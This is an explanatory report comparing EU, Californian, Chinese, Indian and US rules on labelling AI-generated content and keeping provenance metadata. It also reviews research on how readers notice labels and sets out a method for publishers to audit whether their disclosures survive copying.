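| AI provider | Create a machine-readable mark; keep marks on input files if it signed the EU's code | Create a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a visible one | Create a visible label and a metadata label | Create a label and permanent metadata for realistic images, audio and video |
| Publisher | Show a label on deepfakes and on unreviewed text about public matters | None | Declare AI content when posting it to a platform | Declare realistic AI content when posting it to a large social platform |
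| Social platform | Reduce systemic risks, with labels as one option (largest platforms only) | Keep and show standard provenance data | Show a label and create a new metadata record | Show a label (large platforms); do not enable removal of labels or metadata |
| Search engine | As for social platforms | As for social platforms | Depends on whether it counts as a service that spreads content | No specific duty to show a label |
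| Scraper | None | None | Do not remove labels maliciously | None |
| Summariser | Create a mark in its own text | None for text | Create a label for its own text | None for text |

None of the four requires a summariser to repeat the disclosure on a web page it has read.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 sets different duties for providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses one, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Deployers must label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, as well as deepfakes, which are AI images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50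 of the AI Act*, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools.

The duty to label text has a wide exception. A publisher needs no label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, so a spell-check is not enough. News organisations that sign the EU's code of practice can rely on their existing review procedures, as IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains.

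The history website may therefore not need its footer. How tide mills worked is probably not a matter of public interest as the Commission uses the term, which covers subjects such as politics, public health and cultural developments that people might debate. Even an AI-generated article on the council's plan to restore a mill would need no label if the editor had checked its substance and taken responsibility for it. The drawing is not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph, although a photorealistic picture of a mill could be one. Many disclosures by honest publishers are similarly voluntary, and Article 50 does nothing to preserve them.

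Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The extension did not cover publishers' labels or newly launched systems. Nobody has to label content generated before 2 August, though the Commission encourages it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

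The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 took longer. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, explains that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

Article 50 also requires that people receive the disclosure by the time they are first exposed to the content. Suppose the history website publishes an unreviewed AI article on the restoration plan with a proper label under the headline. Many readers will first see the article in a search result that omits the label. The website has the duty to inform them, but it can't control the search result. The law firm Covington reports that the Commission's draft guidelines did not treat services that only pass on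 other people's AI content as deployers, and merely encouraged them to preserve marks and labels.

### What the EU's code asks companies to preserve

The European Commission published a code of practice for Article 50 on 10 June 2026. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page states that it adds no obligations beyond the AI Act. The code (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for measures that signatories must follow and "encouraged" for optional ones.

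| Signatory | What the code asks | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Keep existing metadata marks on content that people put into its system, where feasible | "Will" |
| AI provider | Forbid intentional removal of metadata marks in its terms or documentation | "Will" |
| Platform or search engine | Preserve metadata marks on AI content | "Encouraged" |
| Publisher of a deepfake or public-interest text | Work with distributors to keep the label attached | "Encouraged" |

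The rule in the first row would help if the editor uploaded the signed tide mill drawing to another company's AI tool to remove a smudge. The tool should keep the AI mark if the mark follows an open standard the tool can recognise. But the code allows good-faith changes needed to keep metadata accurate and working, and does not make the company responsible for other companies' marks.

The requirement in the first row does little to preserve an article's disclosure when a chatbot summarizes it. The code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata, so the chatbot's provider only has to add a watermark, and very short text is exempt. The watermark shows that the summary is AI-generated, but not whether the original article was.

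The code gives more useful guidance on where publishers should put labels. It suggests putting them at the top of a text or near the headline, and calls for labels on images and video to be, or appear to be, part of the content. In a deepfake video, the label should reappear at intervals where possible, partly so that clips and screenshots include it.

The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, notes that the Commission's election guidelines also recommend that a label stay on content when users share it on the same platform. That recommendation does not cover copies posted to other platforms.

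Platforms must also report their moderation decisions to a public EU database. Sekwenz counted about 153 million reports in the "Synthetic Media" category from September 2023 to April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions, and only 1.4 million (0.9%) for labels. These figures don't measure how often platforms label AI content, because platforms may label many other posts without reporting them under that category.

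### California's duty on large platforms

California law imposes the clearest duty to keep a disclosure attached. The original AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers AI providers with more than one million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The act does not require them to mark text.

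An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added rules for large online platforms from 1 January 2027. The rules cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. Such a platform must:

1. Check whether content has provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard.
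2. Tell users when reliable data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let them inspect that data.
3. Avoid knowingly stripping the data or its digital signature, as far as this is technically feasible.

C2PA is the obvious candidate for such a standard. None of the platforms in The Washington Post's test kept C2PA metadata, so many will have to change how they process uploads or argue that keeping the data is not feasible. That argument would be weak for resized pictures, because a platform can sign a new manifest for the smaller copy. The word "knowingly" leaves more room for dispute. A company might not realise that its compression software discards metadata, but it would struggle to claim ignorance after someone had told it.

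The platform rule would protect the manifest in the tide mill drawing but not the footer under the article, because the footer is ordinary text. Scrapers and small websites have no duty to preserve either. Violating the rule can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

### China and India

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require AI providers to put visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI content, including text, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. If the provider lets people download or export the content, the file must include the visible label too.

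Platforms that spread content then have to check each file's metadata and choose one of three labels:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If the metadata does not, but the user declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

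In all three cases the platform must also write its own name or code and a content number into the metadata. This addresses a gap in the EU's rules. If a Chinese platform's software discards the tide mill drawing's metadata during resizing, the platform still must put an AI label in the new file. The next platform can read that label even if it never received the original.

The accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, makes this easier by defining one metadata field, `AIGC`, for the content's AI status, the company that produced it and the platform that spread it. The measures also ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or hiding labels. Dropping a footer during scraping because it looks like clutter probably isn't malicious, so the ban does not cover most losses in ordinary processing.

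India's rules cover only images, audio and video that look or sound real and depict a person or event. Text and routine editing are exempt. A service that people can use to create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The service must not enable anyone to change, hide or remove the label, metadata or identifier. The final rules dropped an October 2025 draft's requirement that labels cover at least 10% of a picture.

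In India, social media services with more than five million registered users must also ask users whether an upload is AI-generated before displaying it, take technical steps to check the answer, and label the content if it is. A service that knowingly allows violations risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post.

India's wording suggests that a platform should not remove a label or identifier that arrives with a file, but it is less explicit than California's. Unlike China's, it does not require the platform to sign or write a new record after re-encoding the file.

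### Does US copyright law protect an AI label?

Since 1998, Section 1202 of the US copyright code has restricted the removal of *copyright management information* from creative works. This includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, its identifying numbers and the terms for using it. The list does not mention AI origin, but a disclosure is more likely to qualify if it is part of a listed item, such as the title "How Tide Mills Worked (AI-generated)".

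Even then, a publisher would have to show that whoever removed the information did so intentionally, and knew or had reasonable grounds to know that this would help or hide copyright infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose property-listing software failed to keep the metadata in their photos. They lost on appeal because they could not show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that losing the metadata would lead to infringement. A platform that strips AI metadata to save space could use the same defence.

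The law protects disclosures least when the content is made entirely by AI. US courts do not recognise copyright in a work without a human author, so a site that copies a wholly AI-written article and deletes the label is not concealing infringement of any copyright in the article. Section 1202 might help a photographer whose name and AI disclosure were both removed, but it gives little protection to the disclosure alone.

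### What platforms require from their users

Platforms' own rules also apply to people whom Article 50 exempts, such as someone posting a realistic AI video for fun. YouTube and TikTok require creators to disclose realistic AI content, but these rules do not commit the platforms to keeping the disclosure in the file.

On 2 December 2026, Meta added a penalty for posting realistic AI images, video and audio without a label. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of these posts. When Meta detects one, it will notify the creator, who can add a disclosure or ask for a review to make the post eligible for recommendations again. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new audiences. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images need no label.

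This gives honest creators a commercial reason to disclose AI use, which most laws do not. It could also help with disclosures lost before upload. If the history website's software strips the metadata from a photorealistic picture of a mill, and Meta still detects that the picture is AI-generated, the editor will get a notice and can restore the label. But Instagram missed most of the AI images in Indicator's March audit. Harrison Dupré also questions whether Meta will enforce the policy effectively, given how much harmful AI content it has failed to remove.

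### The case against compulsory preservation

A rule that makes platforms keep provenance data could also make them keep information that endangers someone. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026), an article on the technology site Techdirt, quotes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs C2PA-enabled editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, unaware that her name is in the file.

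The scenario is hypothetical, but its parts are plausible. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that C2PA metadata can include a creator's identity and precise location. C2PA's guidance calls for creators to opt in to sharing such details, but companies that build products with C2PA can override that guidance. Software can redact some details later, though C2PA's analysis of potential harms warns that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases.

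WITNESS supports AI transparency rules in general but objects to how companies and governments might carry them out. It warns that a government could require journalists to attach a verified identity before publishing, without any change to C2PA's specification. With names removed, times, places and device details from many files could still together identify a photographer, even if no single file did.

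Masnick also argues that a label meaning only "some AI was used on this" groups people who write in a second language, or who use AI because of a disability, with people who use it to deceive. Requiring that labels be preserved would spread that ambiguity to every copy. The EU's rules partly address this. Article 50 exempts AI tools that assist with standard editing from marking, and the code encourages publishers to state whether AI generated or modified the content. But that detail is optional, so a label with only the letters "AI" can comply.

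### Keeping the AI field and removing the name

A disclosure of AI origin does not need to name a person, which is the best reply to the privacy objection. A C2PA manifest usually keeps the creator's identity and the AI disclosure in separate assertions. C2PA lets later software redact the identity but not the record of actions, which holds the AI source type. A platform could therefore remove the editor's name from the tide mill drawing's manifest and keep the statement that AI generated it.

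Current rules allow this to different degrees:

- The EU's code tells providers to leave private information out of the additional details they put in metadata. If such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, the code encourages providers to store it separately from the AI disclosure.
- California's ban on stripping covers only *system provenance data*, which cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. Platforms remain free to remove names and other personal data.
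- China's metadata label identifies companies and gives the content a number, but does not require the user's name. A company that keeps its own records could still connect the number to an account.
- India requires a unique identifier where feasible, and services must not enable its removal. The identifier is meant to show which service made the content, but it could also lead back to the user if the service stores the connection.

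California's definition works well for a name in a single file, but it is less clear how it would apply to times and device types that become revealing only when hundreds of files are combined. California also protects provenance data from cameras, so a platform may have to keep the parts of the manifest in the filmmaker's clip that do not identify her, even though deleting the whole manifest would not remove any AI disclosure.

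A narrower rule could require platforms to preserve only the AI source type. Software could copy that value into each new file and discard the rest, which would protect the filmmaker and still label the tide mill drawing. But the copied value would have no signature unless the platform added its own, and California's rule requires large platforms to keep the original signature where they can.

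## Choosing where to put a disclosure and checking that readers see it

Few laws require search engines, scrapers or chatbots to pass on a disclosure, so publishers need to put it somewhere those services will copy anyway. The table compares the four main options.

| | In-text statement | C2PA metadata | Watermark | Registry record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it survives | Any copying that includes the words | Exact copying of the file; resizing only if the software signs a new manifest | Resizing and compression of pictures; light editing of long texts | Most processing, if an identifier, watermark or fingerprint still leads to the record |
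| Who must cooperate | The publisher, and services that copy the part containing it | The AI tool, the publisher's software and every platform that re-encodes the file | The AI company and whoever runs its detector | Whoever maintains the record, and someone who looks it up |
| Do people see it unaided? | Yes | Only if a platform displays it | No | Only if a shop or platform displays it |
| How it can be false | Anyone can write anything | The signer can record the wrong source type | A light AI edit can mark human work, and text detectors flag some unmarked text | The entry is wrong, or a fingerprint matches the wrong work |
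| Main cost | A few words, and perhaps some readers' trust | Software, larger files and sometimes a certificate | Little for the publisher, who depends on the AI company for detection | Storage and upkeep for as long as copies circulate |

The in-text statement is the only disclosure that people can read without software, but it is also the easiest to fake. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media posts, points out that the reliability of self-declared labels depends on social enforcement. A C2PA signature at least identifies the signer.

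Publishers can also combine carriers, and Jia and colleagues favour pairing a manifest with a watermark that leads back to it.

### A research paper, a news image and a web article

The historian whose paper has a section drafted by Claude should put a short statement in the abstract, which many databases store, and a full one in the acknowledgements or a separate AI section. The reference list will still omit the disclosure, but that is acceptable because Claude drafted only one section and the historian revised it. If AI had written the whole paper or found its main result, the disclosure would belong in the title. A watermark would add little, because the historian's revisions weaken it and most readers cannot test for it.

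Suppose a newspaper illustrates a story about restoring a tide mill with a photorealistic AI picture of the finished building. Many people will see the picture without its caption, so the AI label should be inside the picture, far enough from the edge to survive a square crop. The file should also have a signed manifest, the plain digital source type and a watermark that leads to the manifest, since platforms check for different signals. If the newspaper supplies the picture to other outlets, its contract can require them to keep the label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using C2PA alongside watermarks, logs and contractual warranties.

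The best places to disclose that AI wrote the history website's article are the title and first sentence, with details in a note below. If AI had drafted the article and the editor had rewritten it, "AI-assisted" in the byline or first paragraph would be more accurate than a label in the title. The proposed `ai-disclosure` attribute is easy to add, but no search engine company has promised to display it.

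### Ten thousand encounters

An invented example shows how much the position matters for the web article. In one month, people come across it 10,000 times: 1,000 times on its own page, 5,000 in search results, 3,000 in AI answers and 1,000 in citations. A footer notice is present only on the page, at 1,000 encounters. A notice in the title is present on the page, in search results and in citations, and a third of the AI answers repeat it:

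1,000 + 5,000 + 1,000 + (3,000 ÷ 3) = 8,000.

If people notice half of the disclosures in front of them, 500 people learn of the AI origin from the footer and 4,000 from the title. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Informed by the footer | Informed by the title |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 4,000 |
| Search engines cut the label off the title | 500 | 1,500 |
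| No AI answer repeats the label | 500 | 3,500 |
| Every AI answer repeats the label | 500 | 5,000 |
| One person in ten notices the footer, and half notice the title | 100 | 4,000 |
| 7,000 encounters are on the page and 1,000 in each other place | 3,500 | 4,667 |

The result depends most on where people see the article. When most of them open the page, a label in the title reaches only a third more people than one in the footer. Putting the label in the title instead of the footer adds 7,000 encounters, 5,000 of them in search results, so an editor should first check that the label fits within the width Google displays.

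If the same share of people notice the disclosure in both positions, that share does not affect the eight-to-one ratio, but it does determine how many people learn that AI wrote the article. The example counts encounters, so someone who sees the search result and then opens the page is counted twice.

### How many people notice a label

Half may be far too high for a label in a caption. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed the same news article to four groups, totalling 2,870 British adults. Two groups saw it with a news agency's photograph, one with a credit and one without. The other two saw it with a closely matched AI picture, one with a caption stating that it was AI-generated and one without. The researchers later asked everyone whether AI had generated the picture.

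| Picture | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% |
| AI picture, labelled | 51.6% |

The last figure might suggest that half of the participants noticed the label, but almost as many people gave the same answer without one. Suppose that everyone who took in the label answered "yes" and everyone else guessed as the unlabelled group did. Then the share who took it in was

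(51.6 − 45.8) ÷ (100 − 45.8) ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. With about 720 people in each group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they had time to read the caption, though some may have read it and forgotten. At 11%, the footer in the tide mill example would inform 110 people and the title 880.

People are more likely to notice a label when it is prominent and they have a reason to look. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues put a notice at the top of news articles and told participants to read it first, but 6 of the 40 said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a laboratory study of 30 people, found that labels shown with faces drew attention early. Someone scrolling through a feed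 has more to look at than a face and a label, so Adena and colleagues' result is probably a better guide to captions. None of these studies tested a label in a headline.

### Who opens the details

Many platforms put a short label or icon on the content and the explanation behind a click. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* gives figures for its "AI info" label over 29 days in October 2024. An "action" means a user did something with the label, such as clicking it to learn more.

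| Platform | Label views | Actions | Actions per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 1 in 15,000 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 1 in 300 |

Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, whether or not anyone notices it. One person may also see hundreds of labels and open only one, so the share of users who have ever opened a label is higher than these rates. Still, nearly every time a label appears, the user does not see the information that requires a click.

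A correctly signed picture may have no visible label until someone adds one. Young and colleagues shared a February 2026 image with Content Credentials on four platforms. LinkedIn displayed the "cr" icon automatically, while Facebook, TikTok and YouTube showed a label after the person posting the image chose to add one. On all four platforms, viewers had to click to see the details.

Of the 34 people whose results Prajod and colleagues analysed, 22 preferred a detailed notice to a single line, and 8 of the 11 who preferred one line suggested a version that readers could expand. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports eye-tracking results from the same experiment. People's eyes rested on the page for longer and moved around it more with one-line notices than with no notice, while detailed notices had no such effect. The researchers suggest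 that a short label leaves readers with a question they can't answer from the label.

Expandable notices look less useful in Meta's figures than in the interviews. The visible text should tell people who never click what AI did, as "AI-generated picture" does. The label "AI info" leaves unclear whether AI made the picture or cleaned it up.

### The cost of being noticed

A noticeable label can make people trust the work, or its author, less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust even among people who already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text about equally with and without an AI label, but thought the creator of a labeled text was less qualified and less hard-working.

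Other experiments measured whether people believed the content. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. Across several wordings, labels slightly reduced belief in the posts' claims, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the posts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), based on a probability sample of British adults, likewise found that a label made a text seem less accurate but had limited wider effects.

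Labels may matter less for arguments than for pictures. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some were told that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had. Of these participants, 92% believed the label, but it did not significantly change how persuasive or accurate they found the message. One possible reason for the difference is that a picture serves as evidence that something happened, whereas a reader can assess an argument without knowing who made it.

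Losing a subscription may matter more to publishers than a lower trust score. Prajod and colleagues asked participants after each session whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet. With no disclosure, 50% said they would, compared with 44% after one-line notices and 28% after detailed ones. When detailed notices accompanied mostly AI-written articles, 22% would subscribe. Only the drop to 22% was statistically significant, and boredom or growing suspicion may explain part of it, since everyone read the articles without notices first. Trust in the outlet hardly differed, averaging 9.9 out of 15 with no notice, 10.3 with one-line notices and 9.9 with detailed ones.

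Adena and colleagues found that people who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI. The label itself did not significantly change average demand, as would be expected if few people noticed it.

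These results give publishers a reason to disclose AI use where few will see it. Suppose that one informed reader in ten loses interest in the tide mill article. The website then loses 50 readers if the disclosure is in the footer and 400 if it is in the title, while a competitor that discloses nothing loses none. The researchers behind Rachel So made a similar calculation when they rejected an explicit name, so their papers were transparent formally but not in practice.

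Better wording can reduce the penalty without hiding the disclosure. Prajod and colleagues worded their notices to avoid implying that AI had done everything, because earlier research found that readers tend to assume this when they see a bare "AI-generated" label. If an editor has checked the draft, "Drafted by AI, checked by the editor" is short enough for a byline and credits the editor's work.

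### When unlabelled work looks human

Labels on some AI content can also change how people see unlabelled content. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw no labels. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

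Part of that increase is harmless, because many of the unlabelled images were real. The increase was significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, though the study was too small to show whether the two effects differ. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants, also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

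Nearly half of Adena and colleagues' participants thought the uncredited photograph was AI-generated, so the effect does not mean that people assume every unlabelled image is real. Quality may influence the guess. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit unlabelled art they like to humans, whatever its source. If the same is true of writing, a good AI article that loses its label is especially likely to pass as a person's work.

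People also use AI disclosures to judge whether a claim is true, although a disclosure is not evidence of that either way. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the EU and the US, pairing true and false claims with AI and human-made images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI images and 82.1% of those with unlabelled AI images. But compared with the group that saw no labels, the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, and slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

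An honest publisher therefore has a reason to put the sources for a claim near the AI label. The tide mill article may be accurate, and a link to a museum's description of the gate lets readers check.

### False labels and minor edits

In September 2026, Instagram users complained that the platform was labelling ordinary edited photographs as AI. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that the "AI Content" label appeared on photos after people used the background remover in the design program Canva, while some AI-generated images had no label. *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (Qué!, 2026) reported the same two faults in Spain. Neither article gives a count, so the complaints do not show how common the errors were. The cause is also unclear, though gen-ai.news suggests that Meta's software may be reacting to metadata left by editing tools.

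Phones can cause a similar problem. In *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít explains that modern phones combine several exposures and reduce noise with software that someone could reasonably call AI. He reports that photos from Google's Pixel phones can appear on X with an AI label even when the owner only pressed the shutter.

Meta had tried to fix this before, promising that labels would "better reflect the extent of AI used" (PetaPixel, *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*, 2024). Its new penalty for unlabelled AI posts makes false detections more harmful. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Meta's admission that its systems "may not always get this right" and warns that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives. Photographers who ask for a review may lose viewers while they wait.

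Labels on minor edits also make correct labels less informative. If a platform puts the same label on 100 AI-generated pictures and 300 photographs with a cleaned-up background, a viewer who assumes that every labelled picture is AI-generated will be wrong about three quarters of them.

A disclosure of minor AI use need not appear everywhere the work does. A reasonable test is whether knowing about the AI use would change what readers think the work shows, how much they rely on it or who they think created it. Correcting spelling, reducing noise or removing a dust speck normally would not, so a note on the original page or an entry in the manifest is enough unless a journal or a law requires more. Almost all of Prajod and colleagues' interviewees were comfortable with AI editing of news articles.

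The size of an edit is a poor guide to where its disclosure should go. Erasing one bystander from a news photograph may change fewer pixels than reducing noise across the whole picture, but it changes what the photograph shows. Similarly, if a paper's conclusion depends on a single figure supplied by AI, the abstract should disclose the figure's origin.

### How to audit a disclosure

A publisher can check all of this with a small test modeled on Indicator's audits of social media platforms. Indicator posted only AI-generated items, so it could not count false labels. A fuller audit also needs human-made items.

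1. **List the points of encounter.** For the history website, these include its own page, a browser's reader view, search results, image search, news feeds, social media, a reference manager and several chatbots. Visitor statistics and search engines' reports to site owners help show which matter most.
2. **Prepare the test items.** Use a real AI-written article and AI picture with their normal disclosures, a human-written article, an untouched photograph and a photograph with its background removed. Put an unusual but accurate phrase in each article so that a search can find copies. Check the files' metadata before publishing them.
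3. **Publish and wait.** Check each place after a day, a week, a month and three months, because search engines and databases update at different speeds.
4. **Record what each place shows.** Note the date, device, search or question, the exact wording of any label and how many clicks it takes to reach. Keep a screenshot, and download the file to see whether its metadata is still there.
5. **Repeat the chatbot questions.** Answers vary, so ask each question perhaps ten times on each date. Include questions about details in the middle of the article, where the software may never retrieve a passage with the disclosure.
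6. **Count lost and false labels separately.** Leave out places where the item never appeared.

Suppose AI items appear 40 times and the disclosure isn't visible in 14 of those appearances, a loss rate of 35%. Human-made items appear 60 times, 3 of them with an AI label, a false-label rate of 5%. Combining these as 17 errors in 100 appearances would hide how many need each remedy. The editor can move a lost disclosure to the title, but has to ask the platform to correct a false label.

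The editor should also weight each lost disclosure by how often people see the content without it. A disclosure missing from a search result that people see 5,000 times matters more than one missing from a feed with 50 readers.

Small audits can miss rare errors. If none of 20 human-made photographs gets a false label, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 photographs with no false labels.

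Readers can miss a label even when it appears in every screenshot. To test whether they notice it, the editor can show the search result to two groups of people, one with the label and one without, then hide the result and ask who or what wrote the article. The editor needs the unlabelled group because many people will guess "AI" without seeing a label. The difference between the groups' answers gives a better estimate of how many people noticed the label than the labelled group's answers alone.
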